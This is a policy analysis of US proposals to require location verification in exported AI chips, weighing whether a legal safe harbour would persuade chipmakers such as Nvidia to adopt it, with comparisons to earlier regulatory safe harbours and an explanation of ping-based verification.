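The Chip Security Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it was close to being added to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July the bill's Senate managers planned to include it in their version, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking tools. Rocco reports this in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, an article for an advocacy group that supports all three measures. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports.

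Scott's committee has jurisdiction over export controls, and his position had been uncertain. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He approved adding the three measures shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

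On 4 December the negotiated text was expected within days. No public copy appears to have been released by the 5th, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it contains a safe harbour. The June amendment does not contain one. Both chambers would still have to pass the final bill and the president sign it.

### Choosing the least revealing mechanism

A mandate makes companies adopt a mechanism, but Commerce's rule determines which. The amendment's definition of a chip security mechanism includes ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to a trusted server, periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, and periodic attestations, normally by an American company, that it still controls all its chips. Faisal describes the version under negotiation as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it still seems to allow a choice of mechanism.

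Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be periodic. An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. The Supermicro indictment supports the objection, because the defendants allegedly had time to set up their replicas.

An audit's weakness makes it attractive to a chipmaker worried about its liability. Suppose audits reduce diversion of the hypothetical chipmaker's products by only a tenth, from $200 million to $180 million, and give BIS a 3% chance of penalising it. Its expected liability is $10.8 million a year, compared with $50 million if it uses pings. If the rule allows either, the chipmaker will choose audits, although pings would prevent five times as much diversion.

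| Mechanism | Chips diverted per year | Expected liability without relief | Expected liability with 90% relief for pings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits | $180 million | $10.8 million | $10.8 million |
| Ping-based verification | $100 million | $50 million | $5 million |

In this case a safe harbour is still useful after verification becomes compulsory. Relief of 79% or more, available only to companies that use pings, would give that stronger mechanism the lower expected liability. The figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them, but the underlying incentive is hard to avoid, because a company that can choose how much to reveal, and is liable for what it reveals, has a reason to reveal less.

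Commerce could remove the choice, because the amendment lets it set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could require pings in Malaysia and accept attestations from an American cloud company that runs its own data centres. That would be sensible because the attestations require the company to keep continuous control of the chips, which a reseller in Malaysia usually can't do. If Commerce did this, the case for a safe harbour would be much weaker.

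It wouldn't disappear, because a ping system has settings that a rule may not specify. Someone has to decide how often each chip must answer, how long it can stay silent before anyone investigates, and how far a reading may stray before it counts as a warning. A company with full liability would prefer lax settings, and it knows more about its own chips than the officials who would have to write stricter settings. Commerce would also write those settings after what the amendment calls "robust" consultation with the industry.

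Nvidia's recent conduct somewhat supports the view that chipmakers will adopt verification features without a reward. On 30 November, with no safe harbour on offer, it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia presented this as part of a push on national security and export compliance. But Nvidia made the announcement three days before its chief executive faced the Senate committee and while Congress was preparing to legislate, so it is better evidence that political pressure can work than that chipmakers would act without it.

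## Chipmakers' objections and what legal relief would be worth to them

Nvidia changed direction when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers. In August 2025 it had argued publicly against building controls into chips, and in March 2026 its trade association was still opposing the Chip Security Act. Their public objections concerned hackers, foreign customers and untried technology, and a safe harbour does little to address these. A safe harbour might still persuade a chipmaker to accept verification features if it removed a large enough liability, but the penalties BIS has imposed so far are far too small for relief from them to persuade a company of Nvidia's present size.

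### Kill switches and location checks

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building backdoors and kill switches into processors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centres, so an attacker who learned to work the switch could do harm in many places at once. Reber compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users trusted it less because it gave the government access.

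Most of this argument is against disabling chips remotely. Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server to verify its location does not disable the chip or expose the data it is processing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that neither this technique nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Reber also accepted software that customers choose and control, such as the "find my phone" feature on a smartphone. His principle therefore allows a location tool that customers run themselves, but not a compulsory hardware control.

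Nvidia has some reason to worry that one requirement will lead to the other. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a stricter bill for 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require a licence to operate an advanced AI processor, and the chip could connect only after the licence was verified. Such a chip would be close to what Reber argued against.

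The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that an attacker who found a flaw in location checks might learn where sensitive computers are, because American government and military users buy the same chips as foreign customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location verification, replies that modern AI processors can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote party, and that a software update could add location without creating new hardware vulnerabilities.

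The reply is reasonable about hardware, but the new software could have flaws, and so could the servers that store the readings. Chipmakers could reduce the risk by switching the feature on only in exported chips. That would protect most sensitive American users, though not allied governments.

### Whether foreign buyers would leave

Nvidia published Reber's post in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before over possible "tracking and positioning" capabilities in the H20, an AI chip that Washington had just allowed the company to sell in China again. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* identifies the regulator as China's Cyberspace Administration. Transformer suggests that the proposed American tracking law had added to the regulator's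 concerns.

The industry fears that buyers elsewhere will ask the same questions and turn to a supplier whose chips don't report to anyone, most likely Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly calibrated rules could erode the trust on which American chip sales depend. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government order to do so would make American technology look like an arm of the American state.

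Nvidia's business in China is weak evidence for this fear because Nvidia has so little left to lose there. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. Faisal reports that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. Those sales would be worth protecting, but declining to build a verification feature may not protect them, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia before it had any duty to track chips.

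Nvidia has recently acted as though its customers abroad will accept a good deal of supervision. It has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds and has reportedly told foreign data-centre operators that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If Nvidia expected customers to leave over a location check, it probably wouldn't demand that they turn away clients. It may be confident because Huawei, in Transformer's judgement, is far behind American chipmakers in both quality and scale.

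Foreign neoclouds will provide better evidence once they have to install the software, but Nvidia has not set a start date for that requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

A safe harbour also creates a commercial problem that a mandate avoids. If location verification is voluntary, a Malaysian buyer who dislikes it can switch from Nvidia to AMD, which wouldn't help if every American chipmaker had to verify location. The first chipmaker to adopt verification therefore risks losing business to its American rivals as well as to Huawei, and the safe harbour would have to make up for that too.

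### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it had joined other technology groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation.

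Foster says Nvidia representatives told him something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026, in an interview summarised by Newsroom America, that they had helped him with technical questions about the bill. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster said he hadn't asked them why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

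The account comes from a sponsor of the bill and describes informal conversations. It is unclear which of the bill's measures the representatives had in mind, since the bill would also accept site inspections, which companies can clearly carry out. But Foster's recollection is plausible, because the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes an earlier statement by Nvidia that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The SIA's view could also be honest, since it represents many companies, and something Nvidia can do easily may be hard for a smaller member.

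Fleet Intelligence is more persuasive than either statement because it is an existing product. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool that lets customers monitor their processors across several sites. It checks location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia now says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

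That is a small share of what Nvidia sells. Even at an assumed price of $50,000 each, its data-centre revenue for one quarter equals sales of about 2 million processors. After nearly a year, a free, optional tool had reached the equivalent of about 5% of one quarter's sales. Customers planning to resell were the least likely to have chosen it.

The published cost estimates are low. The necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million, according to figures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reported by Transformer. The system would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers near the world's main data centres, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By one of the institute's estimates, a chipmaker could have the feature working in as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

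These figures leave out the cost of the staff who would follow up suspicious readings, and they come from researchers who favour the idea. Even if they are ten times too low, the yearly bill would be at most $125 million, which Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every two and a half hours. Engineering costs therefore can't be the main reason for Nvidia's reluctance, and a safe harbour that covered only those costs would change very little.

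### The penalties beside the revenue

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. At that rate it takes in $300 million, the amount of Seagate's record penalty, about every six hours. AMD, the second American maker of AI processors, had data-centre revenue of $8.5 billion for the quarter, including ordinary server processors (Kovar 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). It would need a little over three days to take in the same amount as Seagate's penalty.

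The comparison is slightly unfair because BIS bases penalties on the value of the illegal sales, and a bigger company can make larger illegal sales. Comparing rates is more informative. For the hypothetical chipmaker with $10 billion of foreign sales and a 1% chance of a penalty, complete immunity was worth at most 0.04% of those sales.

Some foreign buyers might object to the feature and buy elsewhere. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. A chipmaker with the same margin would lose the whole benefit of immunity if the feature cost it 0.05% of its foreign sales, or about one dollar in every 1,900. At a 10% chance of a penalty, the break-even loss is about 0.5%. If BIS caught every diverted chip and always imposed the maximum, penalties would come to 4% of foreign sales. Even then, a chipmaker that expected the feature to cost it more than 5.3% of its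 foreign sales would do better to leave it out and pay the penalties.

These break-even points are so low that even a small chance of losing one large buyer is enough to support the chipmaker's objection. But a lost order costs much less if another customer is waiting for the same chips, so the objection is weakest when demand exceeds supply.

### When relief would be worth more

Legal relief would be worth more to a chipmaker that faced a much larger penalty than any imposed so far. The roughly 50,000 Nvidia processors unaccounted for at Megaspeed would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average value of Megaspeed's imports, and the maximum penalty on them would be twice that, or $3.4 billion. Nvidia would owe that much only if it were liable for all of them, and no published evidence shows that it is liable for any.

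A denial order would be worse for a chipmaker than any fine. Suppose half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from abroad, which is about $215 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. An order that stopped those sales for a year would cost it about $161 billion in gross profit. A chance of about one in 540 that BIS would issue such an order therefore has the same expected cost as a certain penalty the size of Seagate's.

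The table applies these figures to a chipmaker of Nvidia's size. The chances are assumptions. "Full relief" means a safe harbour that removes the threat completely.

| Threat without verification | Assumed chance in a year | Expected cost | Lost foreign sales that would cancel full relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty like Seagate's ($300 million) | 10% | $30 million | $40 million (0.02%) |
| Penalty like Seagate's ($300 million) | 100% | $300 million | $400 million (0.2%) |
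| Maximum penalty on Megaspeed's missing processors ($3.4 billion) | 10% | $340 million | $450 million (0.2%) |
| Maximum penalty on Megaspeed's missing processors ($3.4 billion) | 50% | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion (1.1%) |
| One-year denial order covering all foreign sales | 1% | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion (1%) |
| One-year denial order covering all foreign sales | 5% | $8.1 billion | $10.8 billion (5%) |

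Protection from the threats in the last three rows could outweigh a real commercial risk. A chipmaker that thought verification would cost it half a percent of its foreign sales would accept the feature in exchange for protection from any one of those threats, but would refuse if it faced only a penalty like Seagate's.

The threat of a penalty has to be credible, and a full denial order against Nvidia probably isn't. The chance of one may be below 1%. BIS suspended the denial orders it imposed on Seagate and Applied Materials. An order against Nvidia would also cut off customers in allied countries, and the administration wants those customers to buy American chips.

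BIS could more easily withhold licences, as Senators Banks and Warren have urged, because it can refuse an application without proving that anyone broke a rule. An ordinary safe harbour would not protect a chipmaker from such a refusal, because it limits a company's liability for violations but gives it no right to a licence.

A criminal case would have a different effect because executives can go to prison, and the company's wealth would not make a long sentence easier to bear. The financial penalties would be modest for Nvidia, since even Cadence's criminal penalties, including forfeiture, came to less than $118 million. A location alert that a manager read and ignored could help prosecutors prove that the manager acted wilfully. BIS can't promise immunity from prosecution, and Congress would be unwise to protect someone who had deliberately let a diversion continue. Even with a civil safe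 harbour, executives would therefore still have a reason to be wary of collecting location records.

Congress can also make smuggling unpleasant for a chipmaker without any finding of liability. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive answered House members' questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, two days before his Senate hearing. A safe harbour would not have spared him that questioning, though a verification programme already in place might have given him better answers.

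Permission to sell would probably attract chipmakers more than relief from penalties. If a faster or broader licence let Nvidia sell another $1 billion of chips, it would earn about $750 million in gross profit, two and a half times Seagate's penalty. Six companies backed the Chip Security Act in a letter to congressional leaders, partly because they expected it to bring "faster export approvals" and more sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Nvidia offers its own customers a similar reward by requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Rewarding chipmakers with easier licences would carry some risk for the government, because more chips would go to the places from which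 smugglers take them.

### Which objections a safe harbour would answer

A safe harbour would address the worry that location records will make the chipmaker liable for what its customers do. Reber's post doesn't mention this worry, perhaps because it is minor, but a company also has good reason not to say publicly that it fears what its chips would reveal.

Legal relief would partly answer the complaint that the technology is untested. BIS could agree in advance not to penalise a firm for honest mistakes over doubtful readings. That would make it safer to try the feature on a large scale, which is how the industry would find out whether it works. But legal relief can't make the feature work if it is infeasible.

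Relief from export penalties wouldn't resolve the security objection, because it wouldn't fix a software flaw or compensate a hospital or an air force whose locations had leaked. It also wouldn't affect Foster's plan for operating licences.

Foreign buyers' distrust might even grow. A customer in Malaysia may be willing to run a tool that Nvidia offers for its own reasons. But if Nvidia gets US legal protection for running it, and especially if Nvidia has to pass the readings to BIS, the customer has more reason to see the tool as American surveillance. A voluntary scheme does at least avoid DQIndia's main objection, which was to a direct government order.

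Relief might have more effect if BIS offered it to server makers. If all of the roughly $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case went to China, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion, and Supermicro could face it as the exporter but Nvidia could not. Supermicro is far smaller than Nvidia, so protection from a penalty of that size would be worth much more to it. Supermicro can't add a location feature to Nvidia's processors by itself, but it and every other server maker that wanted the same protection could ask Nvidia for one. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to supply the feature even if its own legal exposure stayed close to zero.

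## What earlier safe harbours did to adoption

No government has yet offered chipmakers legal protection for building in verification features. Governments have offered such protection to companies that sell anti-terrorism equipment, encrypt medical records, run a cybersecurity programme or report their own pollution. Many firms have claimed these protections, but that alone doesn't show that the protections changed what they did. Suppose 60 of 100 hospitals already encrypt their laptops when a law starts to reward encryption, and 70 do so a year later. All 70 can claim the reward, though probably no more than 10 of them started encrypting because of it.

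### The foundry due diligence rule

The closest precedent is a January 2025 BIS rule for foundries and packagers, the companies that assemble finished chips from the dies a foundry makes. A foundry often can't tell whether a design is a restricted AI processor. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a customer may misstate the chip's performance, and the customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a chip as a red flag if it had more than 50 billion transistors and the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit.

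Under the 2025 rule, by contrast, BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry or packager exports is a restricted data-centre chip if it was made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. Unless the firm rebuts that presumption, it needs any licence that such a chip would need. The rule originally gave firms three ways to rebut it.

The simplest safe harbour for a foundry was to work for a designer that BIS trusted. BIS listed 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also accepted "authorized" designers, which had their headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country, had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter. From April 2026, BIS planned to limit authorized status to designers that had applied for full approval, and then only for 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit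 (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies*, BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests for an opinion, which is how designers apply. That forecast is more than twice the number of designers on the original list.

The other two ways depended on who packaged the chip. One of 24 approved packagers could do it, or the foundry could, as long as it did so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. In both cases, the packaging firm had to attest that the chip contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

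BIS estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of each die and adding up the dies. On a process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 140 square millimetres counts as 14 billion. A package with two of these dies has 28 billion, which is under the limit, but a third die would bring it to 42 billion and put it over. A foundry that sends its dies to another company for packaging can't be sure the finished package will stay under the limit, so BIS wanted the packaging company to confirm it.

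An attestation rebuts the presumption but gives the foundry no immunity. The foundry must still investigate its designers, including approved ones, and an unresolved warning sign on BIS's vetting form counts as a red flag. If the attestation is false and the chip is restricted, on a literal reading the foundry is strictly liable for exporting it. BIS would probably be lenient with a foundry that an approved packager had deceived, but it did not promise that when it explained the rule.

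Foundries responded quickly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, cites reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders to Chinese facilities for packaging, even when approved packagers ran them. TSMC seems to have done more than the rule required, since BIS accepted an approved packager's attestation. Chinese designers could not become approved or authorised, so CSIS advised them to switch to approved packagers from other countries. CSIS also found that the rule reached further than the industry had expected, because a 14-nanometre chip of any kind now needed a reliable attestation.

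This is good evidence that BIS can change how chip firms behave by deciding who needs a licence. It is weaker evidence for a safe harbour from penalties, because the foundries' reward was permission to keep shipping. TSMC also had its own reason to be cautious, since one of its dies had turned up in a Huawei processor in 2024. The firms adopted a way of checking customers, which is easier to add than a feature in a chip. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many disguised orders the rule has stopped.

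In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security cut back the ways to rebut the presumption, and TSMC then reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The processes involved are a decade old and produce chips for phones, televisions and cars.

The cut also affects companies that BIS had vetted. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes concern in South Korea that the cut will hurt Samsung's foundry and local packagers, several of which were on the approved list. Their approved status lost part of its value in less than two years. A chipmaker would have to allow for the same risk before designing a feature around a promise from BIS.

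Approved status is also little incentive to a company that can do without it. Tongfu, a Chinese chip packager, holds a permanent licence to use AMD's technology for any customer at plants in Suzhou and Penang. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* argues that this puts Tongfu beyond current US export controls.

### Four older safe harbours

Outside export control, the American schemes most similar to a safe harbour for verifiable chips differ in what they require of a firm and in how much liability they remove.

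| Safe harbour | What the firm must do | What the firm gains | What it can still face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Win federal approval for an anti-terrorism product or service, and carry the required insurance | A cap on damages at the level of that insurance, and no punitive damages | Claims that don't arise from a declared act of terrorism |
| Health-data encryption exception (2009) | Encrypt records to the standard in federal guidance, and keep the key safe | No duty to notify anyone when it loses the records | Penalties for other security failures |
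| Ohio's cybersecurity defence (2018) | Follow a written programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | An affirmative defence to tort claims over a data breach | Contract claims, regulators and other states' laws |
| Environmental Protection Agency audit policy (1995, revised 2000) | Find a violation through its own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it, usually within 60 | No penalty for the seriousness of the violation, and no recommendation to prosecute | Repayment of any profit from the violation; no relief for repeat violations or serious harm |

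### Approved products and written programmes

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies feared that lawsuits over a single attack could bankrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security grants two levels of protection. "Designation" caps damages. "Certification", which requires the department to find that the product is safe and performs as intended, also creates a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defence. That defence normally protects companies that build to the government's specifications. A plaintiff can defeat the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

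The department issued its first approvals in 2004 and has since approved hundreds of products and services, including scanners, guard services and stadium security plans. Companies value the protection enough to apply for it, but it may not be why they developed what they submitted. The National Football League, for example, had been developing its stadium security practices for years before the department certified them in 2008. No published study appears to compare similar products with and without approval, so nobody can say how many of the approved products and services would have been developed anyway.

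Courts have also rarely tested the protection. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the venue's owner, MGM Resorts, asked federal courts to rule that it owed the victims nothing because its security contractor held a certification. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court decided whether the Act applied.

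MGM could make the argument because the Act channels lawsuits to the approved seller and protects the seller's customers and suppliers. A stadium therefore has its own reason to hire a certified contractor. A safe harbour for server makers that use verifiable chips would work the same way.

Ohio's defence requires much less of a company, which doesn't have to apply to anyone. The company adopts a written programme based on one of several frameworks, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's, and scales it to its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. If someone sues the company over a breach, it must persuade the court that the programme was good enough. The legislature described the law as an incentive, not a minimum standard.

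Because companies don't register, nobody knows how many have adopted a programme to qualify. Reported court decisions that depended on the defence are also hard to find. Plaintiffs may decide not to sue when they see a good programme, or companies may seldom think the defence worth raising. A company with customers in many states gains little from it, because it can still face claims under the other states' laws. Several states have since passed similar laws, which is evidence that the idea appeals to legislators but not that it improves security.

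### Encrypted laptops

Under the encryption exception, a hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop doesn't have to tell anyone, a reward that hospitals can easily understand. Since 2009, hospitals and insurers that lose unsecured health records have had to tell the patients within 60 days. They must also tell the government, which publishes every breach that affects 500 people or more, and the local press if the breach affects more than 500 people in one state.

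Reported breaches have since shifted away from laptops, as one would hope. McCoy and Perlis (2018), in *Temporal Trends and Characteristics of Reportable Health Data Breaches, 2010-2017*, found that laptops were the most common source of breached records in 2010, and that network servers and email had overtaken them by 2017. Encryption probably accounts for some of this. But the exception also removes lost encrypted laptops from the statistics, so reports of lost laptops would fall even if hospitals kept losing just as many. Hackers were also attacking servers more often.

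*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studied hospitals before the federal exception took effect and found no fall in publicised data losses where hospitals used encryption software. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has legitimate access, and a hospital that relies on it may become less careful in other ways. Hospitals that expected more trouble may also have been quicker to buy the software, so the study doesn't prove that encryption made anyone careless. It gives some support to the worry that a chipmaker would spend less on investigating its customers if adopting a location feature gave it a safe harbour.

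The exception also depends on the particular device, so an organisation that encrypts only some devices does not qualify when it loses an unencrypted one. The M.D. Anderson cancer centre in Texas had an encryption policy from 2006 but had not applied it everywhere, and in 2012 and 2013 it lost a laptop and two USB drives with unencrypted records on more than 33,000 people. It did not qualify for the exception and had to notify them. The government also fined it $4.3 million, but a federal appeals court cancelled the fine in 2021, partly because the regulation required a mechanism for encryption, which the centre had, and did not require it to encrypt every device.

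### Companies that report on themselves

Researchers know most about the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, because the agency records which facilities disclose violations and researchers can compare these with facilities that don't. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that firms disclosed with those the agency had found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and often involved missing reports or records. Firms may have audited themselves thoroughly and found nothing worse, or they may have disclosed the small violations and kept quiet about the large ones. The agency had pointed to the number of disclosures as a sign of success, but that number is consistent with either explanation.

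Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement measures or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The immunity finding is the most direct evidence from any of these schemes that legal protection encourages firms to come forward. The enforcement finding suggests that firms want protection most when they think they may get caught. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, similarly found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, and that inspectors visited them less often after they disclosed.

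Some evidence suggests that safe harbours also reduced harm. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities improved both their compliance and their environmental performance after disclosing violations and committing to police themselves. But disclosure was voluntary, and facilities whose managers already planned to clean up may have been the most likely to disclose. The study is therefore better evidence that disclosure identifies trustworthy firms than that penalty relief made them trustworthy.

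In November 2026 a White House task force on AI made a similar recommendation for cybersecurity, urging federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a CSIS newsletter. The task force reasoned that existing security standards may be out of date now that AI has made attacks more dangerous. It also wanted clearer reporting requirements with less duplication, and stronger protection from punitive action for companies that run critical infrastructure.

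Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software company's blog post, describes relief for AI companies, while the CSIS newsletter describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. The CSIS account fits better with EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters on a 12 November meeting where the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks.

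The recommendation is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect, and agencies don't have to follow it. An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical details of threats. It was due to expire in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The legal protection did not change in that time, so it was not enough by itself to maintain the volume of sharing.

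### What would carry over to chips

The pollution studies suggest that a safe harbour would do little to persuade chipmakers at the present level of enforcement. Facilities came forward when the agency had been paying attention to them, but BIS has not yet penalised a chipmaker over a customer's resale. Server makers are more like a recently inspected factory, particularly since the Supermicro indictment. Relief from penalties might have a noticeable effect on them now, but probably not on Nvidia until BIS has brought a case.

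BIS would not have to wait if it copied the foundry rule. Foundries changed their practice because every advanced chip needed a licence until they could show otherwise, so a foundry that did nothing would face the requirement on its next order. If BIS waived the November licence requirement for verifiable chips going to countries such as Malaysia, a seller would benefit on its first shipment and would not have to estimate its chance of a fine years later. The seller would also be more likely to keep the feature working, since it would need the waiver for its next shipment.

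A chipmaker would also need to know in advance what counts as compliance. A hospital can check its encryption against federal guidance before a breach, but a company that relies on Ohio's defence learns only afterwards, from a judge, whether its programme was reasonable. Location verification is currently closer to the Ohio case, because no official standard sets how precisely a chip must show its location, how often it must reply or what share of a shipment must respond. BIS has shown that it can write precise tests, such as the foundry limit of 30 billion transistors. But a foundry can calculate a transistor count from a die's area, while a location check also depends on networks and servers that the chipmaker may not control.

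The schemes suggest that someone other than the chipmaker should confirm that the feature meets the standard. The SAFETY Act gives sellers the most certainty because the department examines a product before anyone can sue over it. But this review causes delay, and the department approved nothing until 2004. BIS avoided such a delay with the foundry rule by publishing its lists of trusted companies on the first day. BIS could also use outside laboratories, as BIS (2026) already does for case-by-case licences to China. Those laboratories test performance, which stays much the same after sale, but a location feature runs on software that the chipmaker will update, so a laboratory would have to retest it from time to time.

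The encryption exception is a poor model in one respect, because it excuses a hospital from reporting the loss. That is reasonable if nobody can read the records, but a diverted chip works just as well in Shenzhen even if it can report its location. A chip safe harbour would therefore have to require the firm to disclose what it found, as the pollution policy does. Without disclosure, BIS would also lose the data it needs to judge whether the scheme is working.

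The pollution policy gives a firm relief only for violations it discovers voluntarily, which excludes anything found through monitoring the law already requires. This condition would cause trouble if BIS copied it. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and Commerce makes location checks compulsory, violations found through those checks would not qualify. A chipmaker could earn relief only for violations it discovered by doing more than the law required, such as checking chips more often or visiting a customer whose readings looked odd.

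## What a verification record proves and what terms a safe harbour would need

A location record can be strong evidence that a chip is where it should be. It is weaker evidence that a chip has been smuggled, because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to report a location in Shenzhen. A safe harbour would therefore have to specify what a chipmaker must do when a chip stops responding.

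### How a location check works

Ping-based verification uses a secret key inside each chip and trusted servers, called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark times the round trip. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. The maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

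Suppose a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. A reply in 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 km of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Singapore, so with any reply in under 19 milliseconds the chipmaker can rule out Hainan and the mainland beyond it without knowing which building the chip is in.

With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical outline informed by interviews with seven professors, suggests that each landmark take about 20 measurements and use the fastest, because congestion only slows replies. It also suggests calibrating the system by timing messages between landmarks. Calibration produces smaller circles, but they are statistical estimates, and about one in 20 of the calibration measurements falls outside them. The terms of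 a safe harbour would have to specify whether the calibrated or uncalibrated circles count.

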